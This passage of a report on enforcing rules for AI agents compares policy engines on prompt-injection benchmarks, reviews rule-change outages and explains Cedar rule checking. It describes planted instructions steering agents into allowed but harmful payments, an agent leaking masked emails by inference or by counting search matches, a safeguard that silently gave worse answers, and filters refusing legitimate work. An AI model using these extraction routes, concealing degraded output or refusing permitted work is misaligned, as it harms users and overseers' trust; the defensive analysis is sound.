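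This is probably because a request often doesn't contain what the agent needs to know. A customer might write, "Please refund whichever order the courier lost." Rules based on that sentence can't specify the order, and the courier's message that identifies it could have come from an attacker. MetaPermit uses a different method, but its completion rate also fell sharply on AgentDyn's shopping tasks.

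*Agent-Sentry* (2026), another comparison by a rival, also found that Progent's results depended on the benchmark. Progent completed 93.7% of the legitimate work and blocked 88.4% of the attacks on one benchmark, but completed 69.2% and blocked 97.7% on the rival's own. In one example, a contact called Lily appears in both legitimate tasks and attacks, so a list of permitted recipients can't block the attacks without also breaking the legitimate tasks. In both comparisons, the system that came out ahead belonged to the team that ran the test. But *AgentDyn* also found a loss on open-ended tasks, so the loss is probably real even if its exact size isn't settled.

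The loss in completed tasks also depends on what the rules say. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two policies on AgentDojo through the same enforcement software, and both kept attack success below 1%. When nobody attacked, agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the first policy, which labels information by how trustworthy and confidential it is and tracks those labels through the agent's work. They completed 62.5% under the second, which tests where data came from, and 83.7% under AgentDojo's built-in filter, in which a model picks the tools for each task. A team that compares policy engines on attack success alone would miss the difference between the first two policies.

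Some systems have no such figures. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) demonstrates permissions for agents that use either APIs or a web browser, but with only two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These show how the permissions work, not how often they would block something useful. Kodathala's gateway blocked every attacker's call in AgentDojo's banking tasks, along with one legitimate first-time payment, but the agents attempted only seven of the attacker's calls. When a model resists most attacks itself, the rules are rarely tested, so the results reflect the model more than the rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already been compromised.

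### Harm through calls that the rules allow

*NOMOS* (2026) tests a system of the same name that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. It counts no successful attacks in the AgentDojo banking tests, but planted instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already had, and the rules allowed those payments. The shop has the same problem when a customer lies about a broken machine.

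Information can also leak through inference. In four of the 1,065 trials with Redpanda's full boundary, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agent had worked it out from the person's visible name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while saying it wouldn't reveal the address. Two of these cases were the only failures in the main comparison, a rate of 0.2%.

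In another trial, an agent couldn't see a masked email field but could still search by it. It counted the records with addresses containing "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and reported two, one and one. The database ran each search on the real addresses, and the boundary hid the column only in the results. A customer-service agent that can search orders by card number could find a hidden card's digits the same way, a few at a time.

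The logs recorded no failure in that trial, because the full address never appeared. One of the two judges marked it as a disclosure, and the other said only that the answer revealed that protected data existed. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing searches that match too few records, or limiting how many searches an agent can make, but they tested none of these. Banning all searches on hidden fields would also break legitimate rules that filter records by those fields.

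### Time, and what happens after a refusal

Checking a rule takes almost no time. Uppala's proxy added a median of 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the list of tools, 2.5 at the 95th percentile and 4.4 at the 99th, so the paper's claim of less than 2 milliseconds holds only for typical requests. Nearly all of the delay came from looking up the tools in a database. Checking the agent's attributes took 0.002 milliseconds. Everything ran on one machine, and a real network would add more delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Millstone and colleagues didn't measure the delay their boundary adds.

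Having a model write the rules is much slower. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that, like Progent, generates rules for each task. Its checks took less than a millisecond per step, but its total task time was the longest of any system in the comparison. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the rules took up most of that time. When Sapien had to leave part of a rule open and settle it later, that alone took 74 to 196 seconds.

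A refusal can also end the task. In Sapien's 388 AgentDojo test runs, the engine refused 54 calls. The agent went on to make an allowed call after only 17 of those refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Some of those agents may have been right to stop, but an organization that relies on its agent to recover from refusals should check how often the agent recovers.

### Nobody edited the rules during a test

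Uppala and Millstone and colleagues used the same rules in every trial. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what happens when a shop changes its refund limit while agents are mid-conversation. Progent's rules do change during a task, and when Shi and colleagues attacked the update process with planted requests for wider permissions, attack success rose only slightly. However, those updates apply only within a single task, and the experiments don't cover edits to the operator's standing rules, which stay fixed.

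Redpanda's prototype shows one way such an edit could go wrong. When it holds a call for approval, it stores the call with the version of the rules in force, and it doesn't cancel the call if the rules change. This does no harm in the prototype, which never sends a held call even after approval. But if the shop's system worked the same way and did send approved calls, a manager could approve a $450 refund an hour after the limit dropped to $200. Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's production system ties each approval to a version of the rules, but they report no test of this.

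The descriptions of the data have to change along with the rules. Redpanda's boundary passes on only the fields on its list, so if someone renamed the delivery date field in the order database, the refund agent would stop receiving the date, even though no rule had changed and no violation would appear in the logs.

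## What goes wrong when safety rules are edited in production?

Suppose the shop finds that fraudsters are claiming refunds from its agent, and it decides to lower the limit from $500 to $200. Somebody changes one number and publishes the rule. The edit can fail in five ways:

| Failure | How it could happen at the shop | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks too much | The tool counts in cents, so `< 200` stops every refund of $2 or more | Customers complain |
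| The rule blocks too little | Somebody types 2000 instead of 200 | Nothing, until the shop checks its accounts |
| The edit breaks the engine | The engine crashes when it loads the rule | Every tool call fails |
| The rule reaches only some enforcement points | A second gateway, for the phone agent, keeps the old limit | Nothing, unless somebody compares the gateways |
| The rule is in the wrong mode | The engine logs refunds over the limit but still allows them | Nothing, unless somebody compares the log with the payments |

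Staff usually find out quickly when a rule blocks too much or breaks the engine. The other failures can last for weeks, because every request gets a normal answer.

Most of the public evidence comes from post-mortems that companies write about their own incidents. Companies choose which incidents to explain, and an outage that customers noticed is hard to ignore. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent broken engines and underrepresent rules that quietly allowed too much. For example, a rule left in log-only mode causes no outage, which may be why published examples are hard to find.

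We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases either. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reports that Cloudflare handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in 60 days. One change in that period took down much of the company's network, but he doesn't say how many of the others blocked legitimate requests or let through requests they should have blocked.

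Reviewing a rule can catch a mistake in the rule itself, but not a bug in the engine's code that applies it. For example, a colleague who reads the shop's new rule can spot the extra zero in 2000.

### Cloudflare, July 2019: a rule that wasn't meant to block anything

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites. Its web application firewall tests each request against a set of rules, much as a policy engine tests a tool call. On 2 July 2019, an engineer deployed a small change to the rules that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page.

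The change went out in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall evaluates a rule on real traffic but doesn't act on the result. Evaluating this rule overloaded the processors that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's machines worldwide. Visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic.

The rule contained a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. The part that caused the trouble boils down to `.*.*=.*`, meaning "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text". There are many ways to divide a string between the first two parts, and the software tried them one after another. Graham-Cumming counts the steps for a few short strings:

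| String | Steps to match |
|---|---|
| `x=x` | 23 |
| `x=xx` | 33 |
| `x=xxx` | 45 |
| `x=` followed by 20 x's | 555 |

All four counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of characters after the equals sign. If the formula holds for longer strings, 1,000 characters would take about a million steps.

The engineer followed the normal procedure. A reviewer approved the change, and the automatic tests passed. Those tests sent the firewall many requests to check that it blocked attacks and let other traffic through, but they didn't look for runaway processor use. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against such use while rewriting the firewall to need less processing power.

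Here, a rule edit broke the engine. A plain Cedar rule is unlikely to fail this way because its evaluation time is predictable. But a rule that sends every prompt to a classifier still does so in log-only mode, so it can overload the classifier or slow down the agent.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: a policy with blank fields

Google's cloud services share a component called Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025 it began crashing around the world. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer whose online checkout was affected, reprints Google's full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

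Two weeks earlier, on 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The release caused no problems because the faulty part ran only when a policy required it, and no policy did yet.

On 12 June, a Google Cloud policy change contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied the change worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025), which carries Google's preliminary account, describes the change as an invalid automated quota update.

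The outage probably wouldn't have happened if the policy's fields had been filled in or if the code had handled blank ones. The gradual release didn't help because it tested the new code without the data that would make it fail. The shop could have the same problem if it updated its gateway to support rules about delivery dates, saw no errors for two weeks, and then published its first such rule.

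### Cloudflare, December 2025: switching off a test tool

Removing a rule can be as dangerous as adding one. In early December 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It began gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes.

During the release, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a separate configuration system, which sends changes to the whole network within seconds.

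Cloudflare (2025) explains how this caused an outage. The test tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules. The off switch correctly made the firewall skip that rule, but later code still tried to read the rule's results and raised an error because there were none. Cloudflare had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, so the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

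The error made nearly every request fail for customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy software and its managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

The edit that triggered this outage was reasonable, but the code that applied it had a fault. A team that tests rules before adding them should also test disabling them, particularly if its emergency plan involves disabling rules.

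### Seconds to spread, much longer to undo

These are the times from each change, according to the companies' own accounts:

| | Cloudflare, July 2019 | Google Cloud, June 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change reaches the whole network | Seconds | Seconds | 1 minute |
| Alert or first response | 3 minutes | Within 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Staff finish applying the fix | 25 minutes | Within 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
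| Service recovers | 27 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

Google's preliminary note lists the incident's total duration as three hours. The status entry stayed open for 7 hours 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), and some Google products took longer to recover than Service Control.

In all three cases, staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but the change had already reached everyone. Faster alerts would have shortened the outages, but nearly as many people would still have been affected.

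Recovery was slow partly because the outages disabled the tools that staff needed. In 2019, Cloudflare's engineers couldn't log in to their control panel because the login system ran on the network that was down. Some had also lost access because a security rule had disabled the credentials of people who rarely used the panel. The written rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall, which took too long, so the team shut down the whole firewall instead.

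Google found the cause within ten minutes and had already built an off switch for the new check. But when Service Control restarted in its larger regions, so many copies contacted the database at once that they overloaded it. Google's status page also depended on the failed systems, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed too.

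The shop could create the same problem for itself if staff reach the rule editor through the gateway that the rules control, because a bad rule could lock out the people who need to remove it. Staff need another way in and practice using it.

Both companies promised to roll out changes more slowly. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare said it would release firewall rules in stages, as it already did with other software, and keep a faster route for rules that respond to active attacks. It also restored the limit on processor use, inspected all 3,868 managed rules, and planned to switch to a regular-expression engine with a guaranteed running time.

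Cloudflare evidently didn't extend staged releases to the off switch, which still took effect across the whole network at once in 2025. An outage on 18 November, about two weeks before the December one, had also involved a configuration change that spread instantly. Cloudflare had begun work to prevent a repeat but hadn't finished it by December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out the plan that followed and acknowledges that instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

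Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. Its Snapstone system now packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. But Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change made under the same program. The change was meant to automate a risky manual task.

Google froze changes to Service Control and stopped manual policy updates until it had fixed the system. It promised to copy policy data around the world in steps, with time to check each one, and to keep new features in critical software switched off by default. It also promised to add random delays to restarts so they wouldn't overload the database again.

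Slower releases have a drawback, particularly for safety rules. If fraudsters are emptying the shop's account through the refund agent, a limit that takes two days to reach every gateway gives them two more days to steal. An emergency route is therefore reasonable, but the December outage began during a similarly urgent response, with a step that wasn't itself urgent.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026: a correct rule that two folders escaped

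Copilot answers questions about a user's emails and documents. An organization can write a data-loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using anything labelled "Confidential". In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarizing some confidential emails anyway.

Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for Copilot picking up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to a customer notice quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

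The customers' rules were correct, but Microsoft's code failed to apply them in two places, which had the same effect as a rule reaching only some enforcement points. It isn't clear whether the fault had always existed or a software update introduced it. According to TechInformed (2026), the public records of the incident don't show when the defect began, how many organizations it affected, or how many emails Copilot processed.

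Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft posted its notice on 3 February. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, about three weeks after the first report, and had reached most of the affected systems by 20 February. Cloudflare, by contrast, reversed its December change in under half an hour. Copilot didn't crash or show an error, so people had to notice that its answers included information it shouldn't have used.

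According to DIGIT, Microsoft told the BBC that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. This is plausible because the users had written the emails themselves, and it limits the harm. But these organizations had chosen to keep confidential text away from the AI system altogether, and Copilot processed it anyway, which would have been a failure under the criteria in Redpanda's experiment.

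Office365ITPros tested the fix by sending a message labelled Confidential about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Microsoft could have caught the fault by running this test before release, since sent messages normally end up in Sent Items.

The shop could do something similar by requesting a $201 refund on a dummy order through every gateway each day. If any gateway allows it, the new limit either hasn't reached that gateway or isn't being enforced there.

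Customers can't always fix the problems such a test finds. Microsoft addressed the Copilot bug by deploying a configuration update worldwide, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Until the update arrived, editing the label rule would not have helped an organization whose rule was already correct.

### Grok, May 2025: an edit that skipped review

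On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary.

xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The behavior stopped within a few hours, but xAI didn't explain it publicly until late the next day.

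This was a rule edit only in a loose sense, because a system prompt gives a model instructions but doesn't enforce them. It also doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of failure, because the software worked and the new instruction took effect. The problem was that somebody could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

The instruction also affected far more conversations than its topic would suggest, though xAI's statement doesn't make clear whether the person who wrote it intended that. Unlike a Cedar rule, a sentence in a system prompt has no formal scope. The model determines when the sentence applies, so a reviewer can't tell from reading it which conversations it will change.

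xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person responsible got around it, as Neowin (2025) reports. xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad edit, but only after xAI has made it, and only if the published text matches the one in use.

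This was the second such case that year, after a February incident that xAI also attributed to an unauthorized change, according to The Decoder (2025). The shop's rule-publishing system should refuse any change that a second person hasn't approved, because a written policy would leave employees to decide whether to get approval.

### When filters block legitimate users

Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Between May and early July 2026, it banned around 8,200 users for posting harmless images of grids, such as chessboards and screenshots of video-game inventories (PetaPixel, *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids*, 2026).

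Discord expects some false matches. When its software flags an image, the account is supposed to lose only the ability to upload new content while a person reviews the case. Discord said a bug kept accounts banned after reviewers had cleared them. It later reinstated all of them.

The false matches came from the image filter, but a fault in the code that acts on its results kept the bans in place. Discord didn't attribute them to an edited rule. Most flags can be wrong when harmful material is rare, so the process for lifting mistaken bans matters as much as the threshold for flagging. If the shop holds suspicious refunds for review, it should also check that approved refunds go out.

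New filters can cause similar problems. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to detect risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Flagged sessions went to a less capable model. Anthropic had expected to reroute fewer than 5% of sessions, but within hours researchers were reporting false alarms. In IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the immunologist Derya Unutmaz says that standard terms from cancer research triggered the filter.

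The 5% figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it doesn't show how often the filters were wrong. It is also an average over all users, so it could look fine even if cancer researchers, whose ordinary vocabulary resembles what the filters look for, were flagged so often that they could hardly use the product.

Another safeguard in Fable 5 limited help with building advanced AI systems. When it was triggered, the model gave worse answers without telling the user. After criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard to notify users. A visible block is fairer to users and gives the operator better information. People can report a refusal they think is wrong, but someone who gets a poor answer may assume the model is bad at the task.

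Fable 5's filters came with a new model rather than as an edit to an existing rule. An August 2026 update to Google's Gemini app would be a closer example, if the reports about it are right. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that the app began to refuse harmless requests, including a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. But The AI Downside is an advocacy site relying on users' reports, and the update's release notes didn't mention filters. The complaints don't establish whether Google changed a filter or users ran into something else.

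### Fail open or fail closed?

When the policy engine can't return a decision, an enforcement point can either fail open, letting the request through, or fail closed, refusing it. Cloudflare's engineers effectively chose to fail open in July 2019, when they shut down the firewall to restore traffic. Customers' sites then ran without it for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections still worked.

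Before choosing either, an enforcement point can try to keep using the last rules that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now prefers it where possible. If the shop's new rule file were unreadable, the gateway could keep using the old one.

However, this works only if the software detects that the new file is bad before acting on it. It can also hide a failed edit. If the shop lowers its limit to stop a fraud and the gateway returns to $500 without warning, the fraud continues, so the gateway must also alert somebody.

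When there are no usable old rules, the choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the share of requests that the rule would have refused, *H* the average loss from letting one of those through, and *B* the average loss from refusing a legitimate one. Failing open costs *qH* per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *q*)*B*. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

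With invented figures for three actions, the comparison looks like this:

| Action | *q* | *H* | *B* | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a delivery status | 0.1% | $20 | $1 | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Issue a refund | 2% | $300 | $4 | $6.00 | $3.92 |
| Delete a customer's order history | 0.5% | $2,000 | $1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Failing open makes sense for the delivery status, because customers ask about it often, a refusal annoys them, and the information is rarely sensitive. Reads of a home address or a note from the fraud team should fail closed, because nobody can take the information back once a stranger has seen it.

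A refund can usually wait, so the gateway can hold it until the engine recovers and then evaluate it again. An honest customer then waits a few hours, but if the gateway lets the refund through, the shop may never get the money back. The best argument for failing open is that a long outage in a busy season would leave thousands of customers waiting. In that case, the shop could let very small refunds through, as long as the refund tool enforces the limit itself.

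Deletions should generally fail closed, because a backup may be old or missing and a delay rarely does much harm. But some deletions protect people, and refusing an agent's request to remove a stolen password or a customer's leaked address prolongs the damage. The shop could give those few actions a separate emergency route.

Figures from an ordinary day may also understate the risk of failing open, because *q* can rise during an outage. Once attackers learn that the refund agent is running without its rules, they will send more bad requests. They may even be able to cause the outage, for example by sending text that overloads a classifier.

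Google and Cloudflare both promised to fail open more often after their 2025 outages. This is sensible for many of their checks. If a quota check fails open, some customers may use more than their share for an hour, which is much better than cutting everyone off. But Google's Service Control also checks whether requests are authorized, and failing open there could expose customers' data. In its report, Google promises that Service Control will keep serving requests when a check fails, without distinguishing between quota and authorization checks.

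Different checks on the same agent can therefore fail in different ways. In the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare's proxy crashed because it couldn't read an updated file for its bot detector, a classifier that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. In a later plan, Cloudflare says the proxy should have let traffic through with a reasonable default classification.

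The shop could treat its prompt-injection classifier the same way. If the classifier stops working, the agent can keep answering customers as long as the limits on its tools are still enforced. If the engine that enforces those limits stops working, the agent should stop paying refunds.

A team that buys its guardrails needs to know whether they let prompts through unchecked or refuse them when a check fails. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare reported intermittent failures in the part of its AI security product that detects unsafe topics. The early updates in Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) don't mention which happened to the affected prompts. A customer can find out in advance by making the check fail in a test environment and sending a prompt that it should block.

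That test should cover errors in single rules as well as a complete shutdown. Cedar skips a forbid rule that raises an error, so a gateway that fails closed when the engine is down can still allow a forbidden refund when the engine is running.

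## What can be checked before a changed rule sees live traffic?

The shop can run five kinds of check on its new $200 limit before any customer meets it. Syntax and schema checks look only at the text of the rule. Test cases try the rule on invented requests, replay tries it on real ones from the log, and formal analysis covers every request that could arrive. Each check covers more ground than the one before, but the later ones don't replace the earlier ones:

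| Mistake in the new rule | First check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| A bracket is missing | Syntax |
| `refundAmuont` instead of `refundAmount` | Schema |
| 2000 instead of 200 | A test with a $300 refund |
| `< 200` when the tool counts in cents | Replay of last month's refunds |
| A new exception that loosens the rule for some orders | Formal comparison with the old rule |
| `< 200` when the shop meant "$200 or less" | A test at exactly $200, if the tester works from the requirement |

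### Syntax and schema

A Cedar parser rejects a rule that has a missing bracket or uses a feature the language deliberately omits. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no regular expressions, only a `like` operator with `*` as a wildcard. A Cedar rule therefore can't contain the kind of regular expression that overloaded Cloudflare's firewall in 2019.

The next check validates the rule against the schema, and AgentCore always runs it. Amazon Verified Permissions, which also uses Cedar, makes this check optional. According to AWS's *ValidationSettings*, its `OFF` mode skips validation, so a rule with the misspelled attribute `refundAmuont` would go live.

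A schema check can't catch a wrong number, since 2000 has the same type as 200. AgentCore therefore also runs what AWS calls semantic validation, which looks for rules that are well formed but probably mistaken, such as one that can never match. By default, AgentCore rejects a rule if this validation produces any findings. A developer can override this with `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, but AWS's documentation is inconsistent about its effect. According to the API reference, the analysis still runs but no longer blocks the rule, while according to the developer guide, only the schema checks run.

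A team may need that override quickly. The emergency stop, `forbid(principal, action, resource);`, deliberately denies everything, and AWS lists rules that deny everything among the faults its analysis detects. The shop should find out before an emergency whether the service accepts this rule under the default setting.

### Test cases

A test case is an invented request paired with the decision the rules should return. For a new $200 limit, the most useful tests are at $199, $200 and $201. To write the $200 test, somebody has to decide whether the limit includes exactly $200. The shop should also keep tests for cases the edit shouldn't affect, such as a 120-day-old order, a missing order date and a caller with no role.

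Changing a limit makes some old tests fail, as it should. If the refund limit drops below $300, a test that expects the engine to allow a $300 refund has to change. A reviewer can see what the edit did from the list of failing tests, but this benefit is lost if the developer updates every failing test to match the new rule without reading the tests.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* argues that sample tests catch only obvious problems. Counting only whole-dollar amounts up to $1,000, order ages up to a year and ten roles, the shop has 3.65 million possible refund requests, and it will write tests for perhaps twenty. Developers can also build their own misunderstandings into the tests. A developer who thinks the tool sends amounts in dollars will write `< 200`, then test that the engine allows 150. The test passes, but the real tool sends amounts in cents, so the same refund arrives as 15000.

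### Replaying logged requests

Replay runs the new rules on past requests and compares the decisions with the old ones. It would expose the mistake about cents immediately, because the new rule would refuse almost every refund from last month. At the 5 microseconds per decision that Cutler and colleagues measured for Cedar, a million requests take about five seconds.

The log must contain every attribute as it was at the time of the request, including the date and time. An order that was 80 days old in August is over the 90-day limit in October, so a replay that uses today's date would report a refusal that would not have happened in August. Classifier scores should also come from the log, because the classifier may return a different score if it runs again.

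*NOMOS*, which describes a system for turning written policies into rules, reports an error that only replay caught. A telecom company's policy required staff to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The system turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, although the policy allowed them only then. The rule was well formed and named real tools. But when the developers replayed it on recorded conversations in which an agent without rules had completed its task, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition blocked none of 44 calls to a tool that resumes a phone line, so the developers could remove it from payment requests and keep it for that tool.

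Their replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations. This threshold catches a rule that is backwards, but it lets through rules that block a lot of legitimate work. In the airline tests, the replay didn't flag a rule requiring the customer's confirmation, even though it refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful conversations. The shop would want a much lower threshold and someone to read a sample of the refusals.

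Replay also can't show what happens after the new rule refuses a call. The recorded conversation continues as if the call had gone through, whereas a real agent might ask for a smaller refund or give up. The log also contains only what customers and the agent tried under the old rules. If the shop raises its limit to $700, last month's log may contain hardly any $600 refunds, because the agent had instructions not to attempt them. Live requests can also differ from old ones, which is one reason to run a new rule in shadow mode before enforcing it.

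### Comparing two sets of rules on every possible request

Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit that AWS released in June 2025, doesn't need a list of requests. It translates each set of rules into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the set allows. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the conditions of the permits, and *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are those of the forbids, then a set allows request *r* when

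*A*(*r*) = (*P*₁(*r*) or *P*₂(*r*) or …) and not (*F*₁(*r*) or *F*₂(*r*) or …).

The toolkit gives these formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The theories are facts about things like arithmetic and text, which let the solver prove, without trying any numbers, that no number is both under 50 and over 200.

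Comparing an old set with a new one comes down to two questions, and the answers give one of four verdicts:

| Does the new set allow anything the old one blocked? | Does it block anything the old one allowed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

An example from AWS shows why this is useful. A shop gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include a limited edition. Somebody then edits the exception:

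```
unless {
  context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"])
  && context.input.orderQuantity > 200    // new line
}
```

An extra condition looks like a tighter rule, but it tightens the exception, so the discount applies to more orders. Let *q* be the number of items, and let *L* be true if the order includes a limited edition. The two versions are:

- Old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- New: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

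An order that passes the new version but not the old one must include a limited edition and have between 50 and 200 items. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount only under the new rule. No order can pass the old version but fail the new one, because it would have to both include a limited edition and not include one. The verdict for the discount rule is therefore "more permissive". The refund rule in the same file is unchanged, so its verdict is "equivalent".

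The results AWS shows for this example give only the verdict for each action, so a reviewer still has to work out which orders the change affects and whether anyone intended that.

A team can write down the verdict it expects before editing a rule. Lowering the refund limit from $500 to $200 should make refunds less permissive and leave everything else equivalent. If somebody types 2000 instead, the verdict will be "more permissive", and the publishing system can stop the release. But typing 20 also gives "less permissive", and so does the mistake about cents, because the verdict shows only the direction of a change. Replay helps show its size.

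The comparison also helps when a team wants to tidy up its rules without changing what they allow. In an example from AWS, a photo-sharing app has one long permit that lets owners see all their photos and lets everybody see image files that aren't private. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. Because a forbid overrides every permit, owners can no longer see their own private photos. Tests that an owner can see a public photo and a stranger can't see a private one would both pass. The analysis returns "less permissive", and after the developer moves the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the second permit, it returns "equivalent".

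AWS wrote the translator in Lean and proved that its formulas match Cedar's behavior. If the analysis finds two policy sets equivalent, they give the same answer to every request, and if it finds a difference, at least one request gets a different answer. But the analysis assumes that attributes are accurate, so it can't show the shop that a model might invent an order date. AWS describes the command-line tool as a reference implementation for learning and proof-of-concept work, so a team that wants to block releases automatically may have to build on top of it.

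The comparison doesn't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions, because the formulas describe one request at a time.

### Rules that do nothing

The solver can also examine a single set of rules. One of the mistakes that AWS demonstrates is a refund permit with these conditions:

```
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold" &&
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum"
```

A permit written for "Gold and Platinum" customers instead of "Gold or Platinum" never allows anything, because a customer can't have both tiers. A discount rule for orders of at least 100 items *or* fewer than 100 items has the opposite problem and allows every order.

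Two rules can each look reasonable and still cancel out:

```
permit: tier is Gold, and refundAmount < 100
forbid: tier is Gold or Platinum, and refundAmount < 500
```

This is a shortened version of AWS's code. Every refund that the permit allows is under $100, so the forbid on refunds under $500 blocks it, and gold customers get nothing from the permit. Whoever wrote the forbid may have meant to block refunds *over* $500, but the analysis can only report the conflict. AgentCore runs this kind of check on the whole set when a developer attaches rules to a gateway. If it finds an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

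The most dangerous rule of this type is a forbid that never matches, because no customer will complain. The checks AWS lists for its command-line tool cover permits that have no effect and actions that nobody can perform, but the shop can find a useless forbid by comparing the rule set with and without it. If the verdict is "equivalent", the forbid isn't blocking anything that the permits would allow.

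### A valid rule can still be the wrong rule

For example, as of April 2026, the sample refund rule from AWS still tested for amounts under $500, although the stated limit was "$500 or less". Neither the schema check nor formal analysis would detect the mismatch, because the rule parses, fits its schema, can match real requests and conflicts with nothing. Another AWS page describes almost the same rule as allowing refunds of "less than $500", which is what the code does.

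Formal analysis can't show which of these sentences is correct because it compares rules with other rules. The shop could have a second person write the rule from the requirement, without seeing the first version, and then compare the two. If one wrote `< 500` and the other `<= 500`, the analysis would show that the rules differ, and they would have to ask whoever set the limit. This takes more work than a test at $500, but it can find disagreements nobody thought to test for. It won't help if both people misread the requirement in the same way.

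### Rules that a language model translates from prose

Many companies have their rules in a written document for staff, and a language model can translate it into policy code. In AWS's AgentCore, a developer describes a rule in English and a model writes it in Cedar. The service checks the result against the schema, then runs Cedar Analysis to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It feeds any errors back to the model, which tries again. AWS reports that this loop makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

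In August 2026, AWS extended the method to whole policy documents and to Dogwood. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service splits a document into single rules, because one sentence often contains two rules. It sets aside the rules that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and runs each translation through Dogwood's compiler. If the compiler rejects a translation, the model gets the error messages and can try again a limited number of times.

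AWS demonstrates this with a bank's rules for its customer-service agent:

| Written rule | What the generated rule tests | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of $2,500 or less, in business hours | `amount <= 2500`, and the time of the call | Whether the tool counts in dollars |
| Block a transfer if the 12-hour total would exceed $50,000 | The sum of transfer requests | Whether failed transfers should count |
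| Reject disputes containing a Social Security number | A classifier score of at least 0.2 | Whether the default threshold is right |

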